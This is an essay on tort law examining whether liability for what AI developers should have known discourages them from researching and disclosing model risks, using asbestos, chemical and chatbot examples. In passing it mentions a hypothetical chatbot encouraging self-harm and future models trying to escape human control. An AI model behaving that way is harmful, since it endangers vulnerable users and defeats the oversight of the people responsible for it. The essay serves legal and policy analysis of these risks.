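# Does Liability for What AI Developers Should Have Known Deter Them from Studying and Publishing Risks?

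## What it means to be liable for what a developer should have known

Negligence is the part of tort law that lets people sue for compensation when someone else's carelessness harms them. A company that builds AI models can be liable for dangers it knew about, and also for dangers it missed but a reasonable company in its position would have discovered. Legal scholars disagree about how this affects research into the risks of AI. Some think it makes this research legally risky for companies, because plaintiffs can use the findings as evidence. Others think it compels companies to do the research, because not knowing about a danger is no defense if they should have discovered it. There is also a case for requiring companies by law to do the research.

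Suppose researchers at a company with a popular chatbot begin to suspect that the model, which behaves well in short exchanges, sometimes encourages self-harm after hours of conversation. They have a few troubling transcripts and no measurements. The company could pay for a proper study, with thousands of simulated long conversations and clinicians to grade the replies. If it does, it must decide whether to put the results in a written report and whether to include them in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The company's lawyers will have views on each of these decisions, based mostly on rules that predate AI by decades.

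### The elements of negligence

A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused real damage. Duty is usually easy to prove. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The duty is broad for bodily injury and property damage but narrow for purely emotional or financial harm, so a user who injures himself after talking to a chatbot has a more straightforward claim than a user the chatbot only distresses.

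Breach means failing to take the care a reasonable company would have taken. Courts look at expert opinion, safety statutes and what the rest of the industry does. If other leading developers test their models in long conversations, a developer that skips this testing has a weak defense. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, describes negligence as shifting attention from AI systems to the people who build them. Jurors judge what those people did, including how they tested.

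Causation is harder to prove. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence*, a model jury instruction, requires that the defendant's negligence be "a substantial factor" in the harm. Massachusetts has a plainer test in its model instructions, *Products Liability Claims* (2025), under which jurors ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must tie the injury to the company's carelessness, not just to the chatbot. Even if a jury agrees that the company should have tested long conversations, the family must still show that a test would have exposed the problem and that the company would then have changed the model or held it back.

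Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that now clearly applies to AI developers, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan (2026). Courts have not settled whether a model is a "product". If they decide it is, developers will also be subject to the rules of products liability, including some strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness).

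### Actual and constructive knowledge

Actual knowledge is what a company knew, which plaintiffs usually prove with the company's own documents and witnesses. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a company as knowing because a reasonable company in its position would have known it. Either is enough for most purposes. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025), which covers negligent failure to warn, the plaintiff must prove that the maker "knew or reasonably should have known" both of the danger and that users would not realise it. Similarly, under the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Duty of the supplier; warning* (2025), a supplier has no duty to warn of a risk it did not know about unless ordinary care would have revealed it.

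How much a manufacturer should have known depends on whom the court compares it with. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a US federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert, which meant at a minimum keeping up with the science. Borel had worked with asbestos insulation since the 1930s and developed asbestosis. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968, but one expert witness testified to dozens of articles on asbestos and health from before 1935. The court also held that a manufacturer has a duty to test its products, with research in proportion to the danger. There was evidence that none of the defendants had ever tested its product's effect on insulation workers, and this counted against them. The verdict rested on strict liability, but the court treated the standard for warnings as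 essentially the same as in negligence.

Under the Massachusetts instructions on warranty claims, a maker is responsible for risks that were foreseeable at the time of sale or that reasonable testing would have uncovered before it. The duty to warn can continue after the sale, and it covers significant risks that the maker later discovers or should have discovered. This continuing duty might be a particular concern for a chatbot company that watches its product in use every day, because it has many chances to discover such risks.

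The California Supreme Court limited this liability in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), another asbestos case. The majority reasoned that nobody can warn of an unknowable risk, so it allowed manufacturers to show that the science of the time could not have revealed the risk. It added that a manufacturer might reasonably decide not to warn if its own tests contradicted the scientific community. Such a manufacturer might then escape liability in negligence, even if its tests turned out to be wrong.

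Hardly anyone can say yet what a reasonable AI developer would have found. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "nebulous and pliable concept" and expect courts in different states to apply it differently. There is no settled practice for how many hours of simulated conversation amount to reasonable care. The newer the risk, the easier it is for a company to argue that ordinary diligence would have missed it.

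Some duties depend on actual knowledge. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025), a plaintiff who claims that a company should have recalled or retrofitted a product must prove, among other things, that the company "became aware" of the defect after the sale. If courts apply that rule to chatbots, a study done after release could give a company a duty it would not have had without the study.

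### Why a company's own documents matter

In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents before trial, in a stage called discovery. Plaintiffs' lawyers can demand test results, internal messages and launch memos, and can question employees under oath. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that most viable claims settle before judgment, so a damaging document may raise the price of a settlement even if it never reaches a jury.

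Ramakrishnan explains that a company can offer its record of testing as proof of reasonable care, but plaintiffs can use the same record as evidence of causation and to show that the company knew of the risk. OpenAI has offered such a record as proof of reasonable care in answering a suit over a teenager's suicide.

If the chatbot company runs its study and finds that the model encouraged self-harm in one out of fifty long conversations, a family that later sues has proof that the model can behave this way. Without the study, the family would need its own experts to establish this, perhaps by testing a version of the model that the company has since withdrawn. The report's date also shows when the company knew. If the company then releases the model unchanged, the family doesn't have to speculate about what a test would have found, but it must still show that a different decision would have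 prevented the injury.

Courts ease the burden of proving causation for plaintiffs who have no internal report to rely on. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a federal appeals court held that a judge or jury may infer causation where an act was careless because it raised the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then occurred. More generally, a plaintiff with strong evidence of breach can expect some leeway on causation. This leeway helps a family with a damning internal report, and also one with no report if the failure to test was glaring enough.

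Proof that a company knew of a danger matters most for punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish outrageous conduct. The usual grounds include reckless indifference to the rights of others and conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk. A company that should have known of a danger but didn't normally owes only compensation, while one that knew and went ahead may owe punitive damages too. Ramakrishnan also expects evidence of culpability to increase jury awards for pain and suffering.

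A company that declines to study a risk may still be liable. In the chatbot case, the transcripts and the researchers' worried messages exist before anyone commissions a study, and they are open to discovery. A plaintiff could argue that declining to test despite this evidence was itself reckless. Ignorance protects a company best when nobody inside it suspected anything, but by the time someone is deciding whether to pay for a study, somebody usually does.

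### Willful blindness and strategic ignorance

Willful blindness has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday use, where it often describes a company that avoids inconvenient research. The US Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), and the facts of that case give a fair idea of how much it requires. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a rival's deep fryer abroad, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied it. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. He found none, and Pentalpha began selling its fryer.

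The Court treated willful blindness as knowledge of the patent. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. Deliberate indifference to a known risk was not enough. The Court required more than recklessness, where a defendant knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, or negligence, where it should have known of the risk but did not.

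Strategic ignorance means choosing not to investigate a risk in order to avoid creating evidence of it. Much of it would not meet the Court's test for willful blindness. Researchers with a handful of transcripts may suspect a problem without thinking it highly probable, and leaving a study out of next year's budget is hardly an active step to avoid the truth. Cancelling a study halfway because the early results look bad comes closer to meeting the test. *Global-Tech* was a patent case that borrowed the doctrine from criminal law. A plaintiff in a negligence case seldom needs it to win compensation, since constructive knowledge is enough, and would more likely use it to argue that the company's state of mind was bad enough for punitive damages.

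### Studying, recording and publishing

The chatbot company faces three decisions, and liability may affect each of them differently.

If a company studies the risk, the study may count as the care required by its duty to test, and a reassuring result may justify a decision not to warn. An alarming result gives the company actual knowledge of the risk, so it must either fix the model or explain later why it didn't.

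A team can run tests and record very little. What it finds is still actual knowledge, though harder to prove, and employees can testify about what they saw. Thin records can also hurt the company's defense, because jurors have little reason to believe in careful testing that nobody wrote down. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) goes further, arguing that transparency backed by comprehensive documentation reduces responsible developers' exposure to liability, and supports this with case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. Safety practice is far more settled in aviation and nuclear power than in AI, so the lesson may apply only in part.

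Publishing a finding gives it to people, including plaintiffs' lawyers, who would otherwise need a lawsuit to get it. It may also serve as a partial warning, though perhaps not a good one, because few teenagers read system cards and Massachusetts jurors may consider whether the average user could understand a warning and whether it was forceful enough. If makers must keep up with the science, as the *Borel* court held, one developer's published result adds to what every other developer should have known. A company that doesn't publish helps keep its competitors' ignorance, and possibly the industry's low standard of testing, reasonable.

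Lawsuits are only one reason developers are reluctant to test for risks and disclose them. Ramakrishnan attributes much of this reluctance to ordinary market pressure, since bad news about a product drives customers away and draws scrutiny whether or not anyone sues.

The question is pressing for AI because few people outside the developers can do the research. The asbestos makers lost partly because outside scientists had been publishing on the danger for decades, so Borel could prove what the companies should have known without any study of theirs. With frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, a few companies hold most of the expertise, the models themselves and the records of how people use them. Industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to figures from Stanford's AI Index that Ramakrishnan quotes. Independent testing groups rely on developers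 to give them access voluntarily, and former employees of those developers founded many of the leading groups. An outside psychologist could try long conversations with the chatbot, but could not see how often real users have them or how they end. If the company doesn't study the problem, a plaintiff may have no literature with which to show that it should have known.

The threat of liability can push a company towards studying a risk or away from it. The direction depends on how likely the company is to pay for a harm it never studied, and on how much a record of having studied it would add to the payment.

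## The argument that liability discourages risk research

If a company never studies a danger, others may be unable to prove the danger is real. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that this makes ignorance the sensible choice for many manufacturers. Wagner, a law professor, was writing about latent harms, such as cancers that appear decades after exposure to a chemical. She argued that US courts give manufacturers "immunity for ignorance" and impose a "penalty for knowledge".

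### Immunity for ignorance and the penalty for knowledge

Suppose a factory worker develops cancer twenty years after handling a solvent. To win compensation, the worker must prove that the solvent more likely than not caused the disease. Courts differ over what evidence is enough, but according to Wagner they all require some scientific research showing that the product can cause this kind of injury. Some insist on epidemiological studies, which compare disease rates among people with different exposures.

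For most chemicals this research did not exist. The worker could hardly produce it, because testing one chemical for cancer cost $2 million to $4 million and the government's studies took six to eight years each. So the case would fail before a jury considered how careful the manufacturer had been.

The duty to test, which the *Borel* court stressed in 1973, is little help to the worker. A manufacturer that has done no testing has breached the duty, but the worker still has to prove that the product caused the cancer, and the evidence for that would have to come from the missing tests. Wagner points out this circularity because it lets a manufacturer benefit from its own breach.

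A manufacturer that did test its product could not count on being rewarded for it. Some states gave a complete defense to a company whose research had matched the state of the art, provided that the hazard was revealed only by later advances in science. Other states refused to allow this defense, and plaintiffs usually choose where to sue. Even in a state with the defense, a manufacturer could not tell in advance how much testing a court would expect. If a jury decided that the testing fell slightly short, the company lost the defense, and the plaintiff could use any bad results against it. The plaintiff would also almost certainly ask for punitive damages, arguing that it was reckless to sell a product after the company's own research had shown it to be dangerous.

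Wagner uses the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's idea of law as a "choosing system", in which people can find out roughly what legal consequences each course of action will have. She would be surprised to see a manufacturer do any voluntary research on long-term hazards if ignorance costs it almost nothing and knowledge could bankrupt it. She reports that about 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity data.

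### Questions that testing could have answered

Practical experiments cannot answer some questions about a chemical. Wagner calls these trans-scientific uncertainties, a term she takes from the physicist Alvin Weinberg. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals, a laboratory would have to feed it to three million animals and raise three million more without it. Even then, the result might not hold for people, and researchers cannot ethically give people a suspected poison to find out.

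Other questions remain open only because nobody has paid for the tests. Wagner calls these preventable uncertainties. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had listed 33 laboratory tests for judging a chemical's risks to health, and one or two could be enough for a first screening. Such tests estimate the danger to humans only roughly, sometimes to within a few orders of magnitude, but they are still much more informative than no testing.

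Courts make the plaintiff bear the burden of both kinds of uncertainty. For trans-scientific uncertainties, this decides who should suffer from the limits of science, which no incentive to test would change. Wagner objects to treating preventable uncertainties the same way. The manufacturer knows what is in the product, which is often a trade secret, receives users' complaints, and can change the design before the product goes on sale. When the injured person must supply evidence that the manufacturer could have produced more cheaply, the manufacturer has a reason not to produce it.

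The distinction is useful for AI too. A developer could find out how often its chatbot encourages self-harm after hours of conversation by simulating enough conversations. But tests of today's model may be unable to settle whether a much more capable successor would try to escape human control. A change in the developer's incentives could produce an answer soon only for the first kind of question.

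### Why a company might decide not to test

Margaret Berger, another law professor, reached a similar conclusion in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997). To prove general causation, a plaintiff must show that a product can cause a given kind of injury. Nagareda (1998), in *Outrageous Fortune and the Criminalization of Mass Torts*, quotes Berger's description of a typical defendant in mass litigation, a company that tested too little at the start, kept quiet when potential problems emerged, and did no further research when it received bad news. Doing less at each stage left future plaintiffs with less evidence of general causation. Berger wanted courts to drop the requirement in such cases. Ramakrishnan cites her explanation of why a rational company may see testing and disclosure as against its interest.

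Companies have behaved in this way even after their own staff or customers warned them. A.H. Robins had been selling the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, for nearly three years when its project coordinator wrote that it was about time to collect data on how the womb affected the device. Wagner also describes how Johnson & Johnson received 150 of the more serious complaints about its tampons between 1975 and 1980. It checked leftover tampons against its manufacturing specifications when customers cooperated, but by the time of a later trial it had not studied whether tampons were related to vaginal infection. Its experts testified that no study had proved that tampons caused toxic shock syndrome, a sometimes fatal bacterial illness.

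That defense works best if nobody else does the research. In this case, the US Centers for Disease Control had linked the illness to tampons in 1980. Within a few weeks of starting a second study, it had traced the illness to a bacterium that thrived in some women who used tampons. A California appeals court interpreted state-of-the-art testing to include follow-up studies of complaints like those Johnson & Johnson had received.

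Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, extends the argument to companies that try to control what outsiders learn. Scholars have documented a "playbook" of strategies companies have used to manipulate the scientific record on their products, especially in biomedicine. Because plaintiffs need this record to prove causation, a company may find it cheaper to influence the research than to give up a profitable product that harms people. Strategic ignorance is one of several ways to limit the evidence, and a company can combine it with its own studies designed to reassure.

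Liability is only part of the explanation, as Wagner acknowledges. Consumers tend to assume that products are safe, so they seldom pay extra for well-tested ones. A manager who puts off an expensive study can expect to be promoted, perhaps at another company, before anyone falls ill. Regulators can also discourage research. A manufacturer that reported a worrying result to the Environmental Protection Agency risked demands for further tests or restrictions on sales, while one with nothing to report would probably escape attention.

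### The argument applied to AI developers

Ramakrishnan's argument about frontier AI starts with this market pressure, which discourages a developer from running tests that might produce alarming results and from looking closely at any such results it gets.

The prospect of lawsuits adds to this pressure, because a finding like the one in the chatbot example helps a plaintiff prove both causation and the knowledge that can justify punitive damages. A document that would otherwise only embarrass the company could therefore cost it a lot of money in court.

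The incentive to avoid creating evidence can also affect how a developer releases a model. The developer can publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run it. Or it can keep the weights private and let customers use the model through its servers, which can log what they do. If the weights are public, victims of a cyberattack will have more trouble proving that the criminal used that model. Ramakrishnan points out that the need to prove causation therefore favors the riskier release. Under negligence, the developer must weigh this advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release careless.

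In other industries, regulators push companies to test their products. US agencies can order recalls of dangerous consumer products, investigate defects in cars and require tests of chemicals. Ramakrishnan argues that because AI has no comparable regime, a narrowly self-interested developer probably has less reason to test and disclose than a similar manufacturer in those industries.

This step is weaker than the others. Ramakrishnan himself notes that frontier AI statutes in California and New York now require developers to adopt safety protocols against some catastrophic behavior, although he considers regulation of AI development weak overall. He names the Toxic Substances Control Act as one of the laws that encourage testing outside AI, but Wagner found in 1997 that the agency enforcing it rarely managed to require testing. The contrast with drugs and pesticides, which manufacturers had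 to test before sale, is more convincing.

The last step in the argument is that everyone else depends on what the developers find. Outsiders could study chemicals, and Wagner found that researchers at universities and institutes had written nearly all the recent human studies of the chemicals she sampled. With frontier AI, the developers have most of the expertise and control access to the models. Some of the worst possible dangers are also poorly understood, including AI systems that evade human control and models that help someone make a biological weapon. Ramakrishnan thinks that learning more about such risks is plausibly the most urgent task in governing frontier AI. He also thinks tort law is the only law that yet covers AI development as a whole, and he finds it "quite disturbing" that this law is likely to get in the way of that learning.

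Ramakrishnan used to be more confident in tort law. In September 2024 he published an article in *The Wall Street Journal* titled "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". He argued that highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged and that AI safety was so poorly understood that detailed regulation might be premature. By 2026 he thought that AI safety was still poorly understood but that the dangerous capabilities were now emerging, with models rivaling all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

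Ramakrishnan still prefers negligence to the other kinds of tort liability, but he now wants the law to require developers to investigate risks, with independent parties checking that they do. He says he changed his mind because of what the models can do. He does not report that fear of lawsuits had stopped any particular research, so his change of view is only weak evidence that such fear deters research.

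### Where the argument is weakest

The argument assumes that companies act in their narrow self-interest. Ramakrishnan says it would be a mistake to treat frontier developers as entirely self-interested, but just as unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers of dangerous products. Many of their employees joined because they worry about AI, and research into how a model misbehaves can also make it a better product.

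A company that intends to test its products may still resist when the tests cost money. Wagner considers whether the chemical company Monsanto is an exception to her rule. Its chief executive said in 1981 that the company took the lead in testing and that its need for testing programs had nothing to do with regulators. Monsanto later objected when the Environmental Protection Agency required two screening tests on several of its chemicals, at an estimated $200,000 to $328,000 per chemical. Wagner infers that Monsanto may not have been doing even these basic tests voluntarily.

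Ramakrishnan observes that in a negligence regime, a general counsel can tell the company's leaders that matching or exceeding the best testing practices will give them some legal protection. This advice is most persuasive when the lawyer expects reassuring results. But a company can't know the results in advance, so it has to weigh the protection it would get from a good result, or simply from having done the study, against the damage a bad result could do.

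A company can save money by acting on a bad research result. Plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that recalling the Dalkon Shield in 1974 would have cost A.H. Robins about $50 million, compared with the nearly $500 million it had spent on settlements and legal bills by 1985. Wagner accepts that internal research can help a manufacturer decide when to withdraw a product and so limit the number of future plaintiffs. The law penalizes knowledge of a danger most heavily when a company keeps selling the product anyway, and it has good reason to punish that. An AI developer may be in a harder position, because it might discover a behavior it does not know how to remove and then have to choose between withdrawing a valuable model and selling it with the finding in its records.

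Ignorance also protects manufacturers less than Wagner's word "immunity" suggests. Dow Corning, the leading maker of silicone breast implants, was in bankruptcy by the time Nagareda wrote, even though research had largely failed to support the claim that silicone caused connective tissue disease. He attributes the bankruptcy mainly to manufacturers' fear that jurors would award damages out of moral outrage. Newspapers had reported that Dow Corning's scientists pressed for more research and that the company put it off for over a decade.

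That case can support either side. Dow Corning had failed to test its product, and it paid heavily despite weak evidence of causation. But the outrage came partly from records of what its employees had suspected, and courts had upheld punitive damages partly because the company concealed bad results. A manufacturer whose staff had never raised the question might have fared better. Wagner herself thinks juries sometimes overlook gaps in the scientific evidence when a company has been careless about testing, so ignorance can hurt a company in court as well as protect it.

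Her argument is strongest for harms that take years to appear and have many possible causes. She expects plaintiffs to have an easier time when an injury follows quickly or when a rare disease points to one product. Many chatbot injuries are closer to these easier cases, because the injury may come within days and the conversation may survive. If the model is still available, an expert could also run new simulated conversations for a plaintiff without waiting years for results.

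Adam Raine's estate, which is suing OpenAI over the teenager's suicide, bases part of its case on the allegation that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Proving that a chatbot caused a death can still be difficult, and Ramakrishnan expects the evidence to be unclear in many cases where a child was already mentally ill. A cyberattack by an unidentified user of a model with public weights would be even harder to trace, so ignorance of the risk would give the developer stronger protection from liability.

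Wagner concedes that nobody can prove that tort rules cause manufacturers to avoid learning about latent hazards, since market pressure and weak regulation would lead to much of the same behavior. But she shows that research can attract lawsuits. Claims over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, rose sharply after a single epidemiological study in 1979 suggested that it might cause birth defects, although scientists later moved towards the view that the drug was at most a weak cause. This gives manufacturers a reason to fear research, but it does not show how many studies they cancelled as a result.

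Liability for what a company should have known plays a limited part in discouraging risk research. In Wagner's account, a manufacturer that never tested fails that standard but escapes liability because the plaintiff cannot prove causation. It could escape strict liability the same way, even though its knowledge would not matter there. Ramakrishnan likewise thinks any liability to pay compensation will tend to discourage investigation, and that proof of actual knowledge makes the problem worse by exposing the company to punitive damages.

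Holding developers liable for risks they should have known about, a standard called constructive knowledge, adds to the deterrent mainly because the standard is vague. A developer cannot be sure that any amount of testing will satisfy a jury. But where a plaintiff can prove causation without the company's research, the standard makes it more expensive for the company not to know about a risk.

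## The argument that liability compels diligence

A company that never tests its product may still be liable for dangers that tests would have revealed, and it will be unable to show that it looked for them. On this view, liability for constructive knowledge gives companies a reason to investigate. Wagner's point about causation matters less when others have already studied the danger.

### Ignorance as a defense

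US courts were rejecting pleas of ignorance long before the asbestos cases. Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick when a wheel collapsed, throwing him from the car. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable supplier and argued that it had no duty to inspect it. New York's highest court held in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), which appears in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, that a car manufacturer had to put the components through "ordinary and simple tests" before selling the car.

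Judge Wisdom's opinion in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973) extended this reasoning to a danger that a simple inspection would not reveal. Asbestosis usually appears ten to twenty-five years or more after a worker first inhales the dust. The manufacturers relied on a 1945 survey of Navy shipyards, which found only three cases among insulation workers and described the work as relatively safe. But 95% of those workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, too short for the disease to show. In 1965 Irving Selikoff and colleagues published X-ray results for over a thousand insulation workers. The X-rays were abnormal in about 10% of those who had started within the past ten years and 94% of those who had started at least forty years earlier.

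A manufacturer could have looked for the same pattern among its customers' workers. On appeal, the defendants objected that the trial judge had implied they had an independent duty to test. Judge Wisdom rejected the objection, writing that a manufacturer may not "rely unquestioningly on others to sound the hue and cry". He also put the burden on each manufacturer to show that it had done enough. A company that had done no research would find this hard to show.

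The case also connects testing with warning. Three of the six manufacturers had added labels between 1964 and 1966, saying that inhaling too much asbestos over long periods "may be harmful". When the manufacturers asked for a rehearing, the court answered that the labels gave workers no idea they risked a fatal illness. It called the advice to avoid breathing the dust "black humor", since insulation workers had no way to avoid it. A company that has never measured a danger will find it hard to describe how serious it is. If a chatbot's developer warned only that long conversations "may" produce unsafe replies, a jury might also find that warning inadequate.

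The jury in *Borel* put the damages at $79,436. It found four of the six manufacturers negligent but none grossly negligent. In Texas, a finding of gross negligence could have led to punitive damages. Because the jury also found Borel himself careless, he won on strict liability rather than negligence. The manufacturers' failure to test therefore did not spare them from paying compensation, but they paid no punitive damages.

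### When competitors run the tests

A jury has no obvious way to decide how much testing is enough, so what other companies do matters a lot. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts generally treat a departure from an industry's safety standards, customs or best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) apply this to AI in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a report for the research organization RAND. They warn that a developer may substantially increase its liability if it skips common practices such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, without doing something comparably rigorous instead.

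Custom also gives careful developers some influence over careless ones. The RAND report suggests that developers publicize new safety procedures and get industry bodies to adopt them as standards, since courts may then consider them when judging other companies. A developer that publishes a good method for testing long conversations makes it harder for its competitors to defend having no method. It can do so without disclosing what the method revealed about its own model, so developers may have more incentive to share methods than findings.

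A whole industry can also be careless. *Catastrophic Liability* discusses a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver, and neither did most other tugs. The court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. By the same reasoning, a court could find an AI developer negligent for omitting a cheap and useful test, even if every other developer omitted it too.

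The paper also argues that voluntary standards already have legal force. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a framework for managing AI risks, and its guidance on generative AI suggests having a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risks. Because many developers did not appear to have such a plan, the paper concluded in 2025 that they were probably already breaching their duty of care. This conclusion seems too strong. A jury may treat a voluntary framework as evidence of what is reasonable, but the institute lets companies decide how to apply it. A plaintiff would also have to show that a plan would have prevented a particular injury.

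Custom gives a developer a reason to run the tests that its competitors run, but little reason to look for a danger that nobody has tested for. If most developers measure how their models respond to requests for help with cyberattacks, a company that does the same will look diligent, even if it has ignored early signs of a less familiar problem. The tugboat case could still help a plaintiff, but only if the jury agrees that the missing test was an obvious one to run.

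### Test records as evidence of care

A developer accused of carelessness can offer its test records as a defense, as OpenAI has done in the Raine suit. This gives a company's lawyers an argument for testing that they would not have under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan thinks the argument is especially useful when a model could cause more harm than its developer could pay for. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety program costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% chance, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1% chance.

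Under strict liability, a catastrophe would cost the company its $5 billion whichever program it had chosen. Upgrading from the basic program to the advanced one would cost an extra $40 million and reduce the company's expected loss by only $25 million, so a self-interested company wouldn't upgrade. Under negligence, a jury might decide that a company with the advanced program had taken reasonable care. If the company could be sure of this, upgrading would remove the whole $50 million expected loss it faces with the basic program, which would justify the extra $40 million.

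But this incentive can fail even with the same numbers. Moving from the advanced program to the comprehensive one would cost $150 million and prevent $800 million of expected harm, so a jury that weighed costs against benefits might well require it. The company would then have to spend $190 million more than the basic program costs to avoid an expected loss of $50 million, so it would do better to keep the basic program and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the incentive depends on how closely courts' judgments of reasonable care follow the reductions in risk.

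The case studies in *Catastrophic Liability* vary in how strongly they support the value of good records. The most direct evidence comes from nuclear power, where Decker and Rauhut worked with judges, attorneys and insurers. They found that good records of how an operator manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make it easier to get insurance and financing. Judges decide claims and insurers pay them, so their views are useful evidence. But US law caps nuclear operators' liability for radiation accidents, which limits how much a damaging document can cost them.

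The aviation example is better evidence for mandatory documentation than for the idea that the threat of lawsuits would lead companies to document their work voluntarily. Standards for aircraft software require documentation at every stage of development, and regulators can audit it. The paper argues that these requirements have helped innovation by making liability more predictable. That may be right, but manufacturers keep these records because regulators demand them.

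Patients injured after a doctor used an AI system have trouble showing whether the doctor or the software was at fault. The paper treats this as a reason for developers to disclose more. The difficulty gives the public good reason to want disclosure, but it also suggests that a careless developer can benefit from disclosing little.

Cybersecurity has an established system for reporting software flaws and coordinating repairs. Disclosure is relatively safe for a company that can fix the flaw, but the paper concedes that removing a dangerous capability from an AI model may require retraining the model completely. The four industries give some reason to think that good records help a company that manages its risks well, but they are less informative about a developer that finds a danger it can't remove.

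### What lawsuits reveal about companies

In the 1990s, doctors' organizations in several countries lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability in malpractice cases, even though doctors would lose more often under strict liability. Jacob and Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, attribute this to doctors' concern for their reputations, which insurance can't restore even though it usually pays the damages. Under strict liability, a patient has to prove only that the treatment caused the harm. Under negligence, the patient's lawyers must also investigate how the doctor worked and whether other doctors would have done better, and future patients can use what they find.

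A lawsuit can affect a company's reputation because discovery can bring out emails and test results that no outsider had seen. Journalists like to use court documents because readers trust them and because accurate reporting from them carries little risk of a libel suit. Customers then have to judge whether the problem is likely to happen again. Jacob and Shapira cite a study of plane crashes which found that an airline's share price fell when *The Wall Street Journal* blamed something internal, such as poor maintenance, but not when it blamed the weather or an airport's ground crew.

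A lawsuit can have this effect without reaching a verdict. The *Chicago Tribune* used depositions and other documents from parents' lawsuits to expose defective cribs and car seats, in reporting that won a Pulitzer Prize in 2008. The manufacturers had settled those cases, but only after the plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained the evidence.

Jacob and Shapira conclude that negligence may suit some dangerous new technologies better than strict liability, although many scholars recommend the opposite. Their main example is the self-driving car. After a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in 2016, early reports blamed the system and the company's shares fell 3%. Seven months later, federal investigators found no defect and blamed the driver, and the shares rose. The example shows that investors care who was at fault, but because a regulator investigated, it doesn't show that lawsuits are needed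 to determine fault. Jacob and Shapira reply that regulators have too few resources to investigate every accident.

Fluet and Mungan (2025) support part of this argument with a formal model in *Informational Properties of Liability Regimes*. They find that damage to defendants' reputations weakens the case for strict liability when, as is typical, courts do not find most defendants liable.

The theory predicts that an AI developer will test more carefully if it expects plaintiffs' lawyers to examine its tests and launch decisions in public. This effect may be weak for several reasons. Most lawsuits settle, usually confidentially. Customers can't punish a developer by leaving if its competitors are no better. Markets also react much more strongly when a company mistreats its own customers or investors than when it harms strangers. A developer might therefore lose a lot of business if its chatbot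 harms users, but very little if its model helps criminals attack a hospital.

Fear of exposure can also discourage research. According to Jacob and Shapira, a company's reputation suffers most when people think it acted intentionally and could have prevented the harm. An internal report that predicted the injury is good evidence of both, so it can damage the company's reputation as well as its legal defense.

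Ramakrishnan accepts that requiring proof of fault reveals useful information. He cites a study that found that private lawsuits played a direct part in starting car recalls. Still, he would relax the requirement when an AI model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. A jury could then infer from the malfunction itself that the developer had been careless, without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

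One of his reasons is that it would be unfair to make someone with a strong claim bear extra expense and uncertainty so that the public can learn more about the company. He also expects plaintiffs to investigate anyway in the hope of larger damages, and he is probably right, as the early suits against OpenAI suggest. But a lawyer seeking punitive damages will concentrate on what the company knew and ignored, so the investigations that still took place might do more to punish companies for knowing about risks than to expose their failure to look for them.

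### Proving what a missing test would have found

Many US courts will not hold a company liable just because it failed to test. In *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle* (1989), a case about an intrauterine contraceptive, a federal court in Minnesota reasoned that a failure to test causes an injury only if the company then sells a product with a bad design, a manufacturing fault or an inadequate warning. The court therefore treated testing as part of a manufacturer's other duties.

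A California appeals court took a similar position in *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a case about silicone breast implants. It refused to recognize an independent duty to do long-term testing where the connection to the plaintiff's injury would depend on the results of tests that nobody had done.

Under this approach, a plaintiff has to prove every step between the missing test and the injury, including how the company would have responded to its result. A company with no records can dispute each one.

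Borel proved all of them. Published research had established the danger, and nobody disputed that asbestos dust had caused his asbestosis. He had also testified before he died, "If I had known I would have gotten out of it," so the jury could conclude that a proper warning would have saved him. The jury held the manufacturers liable for failing to give that warning. The court used strong language about testing to help show what the manufacturers should have foreseen, but it never had to guess what an unprecedented study would have found.

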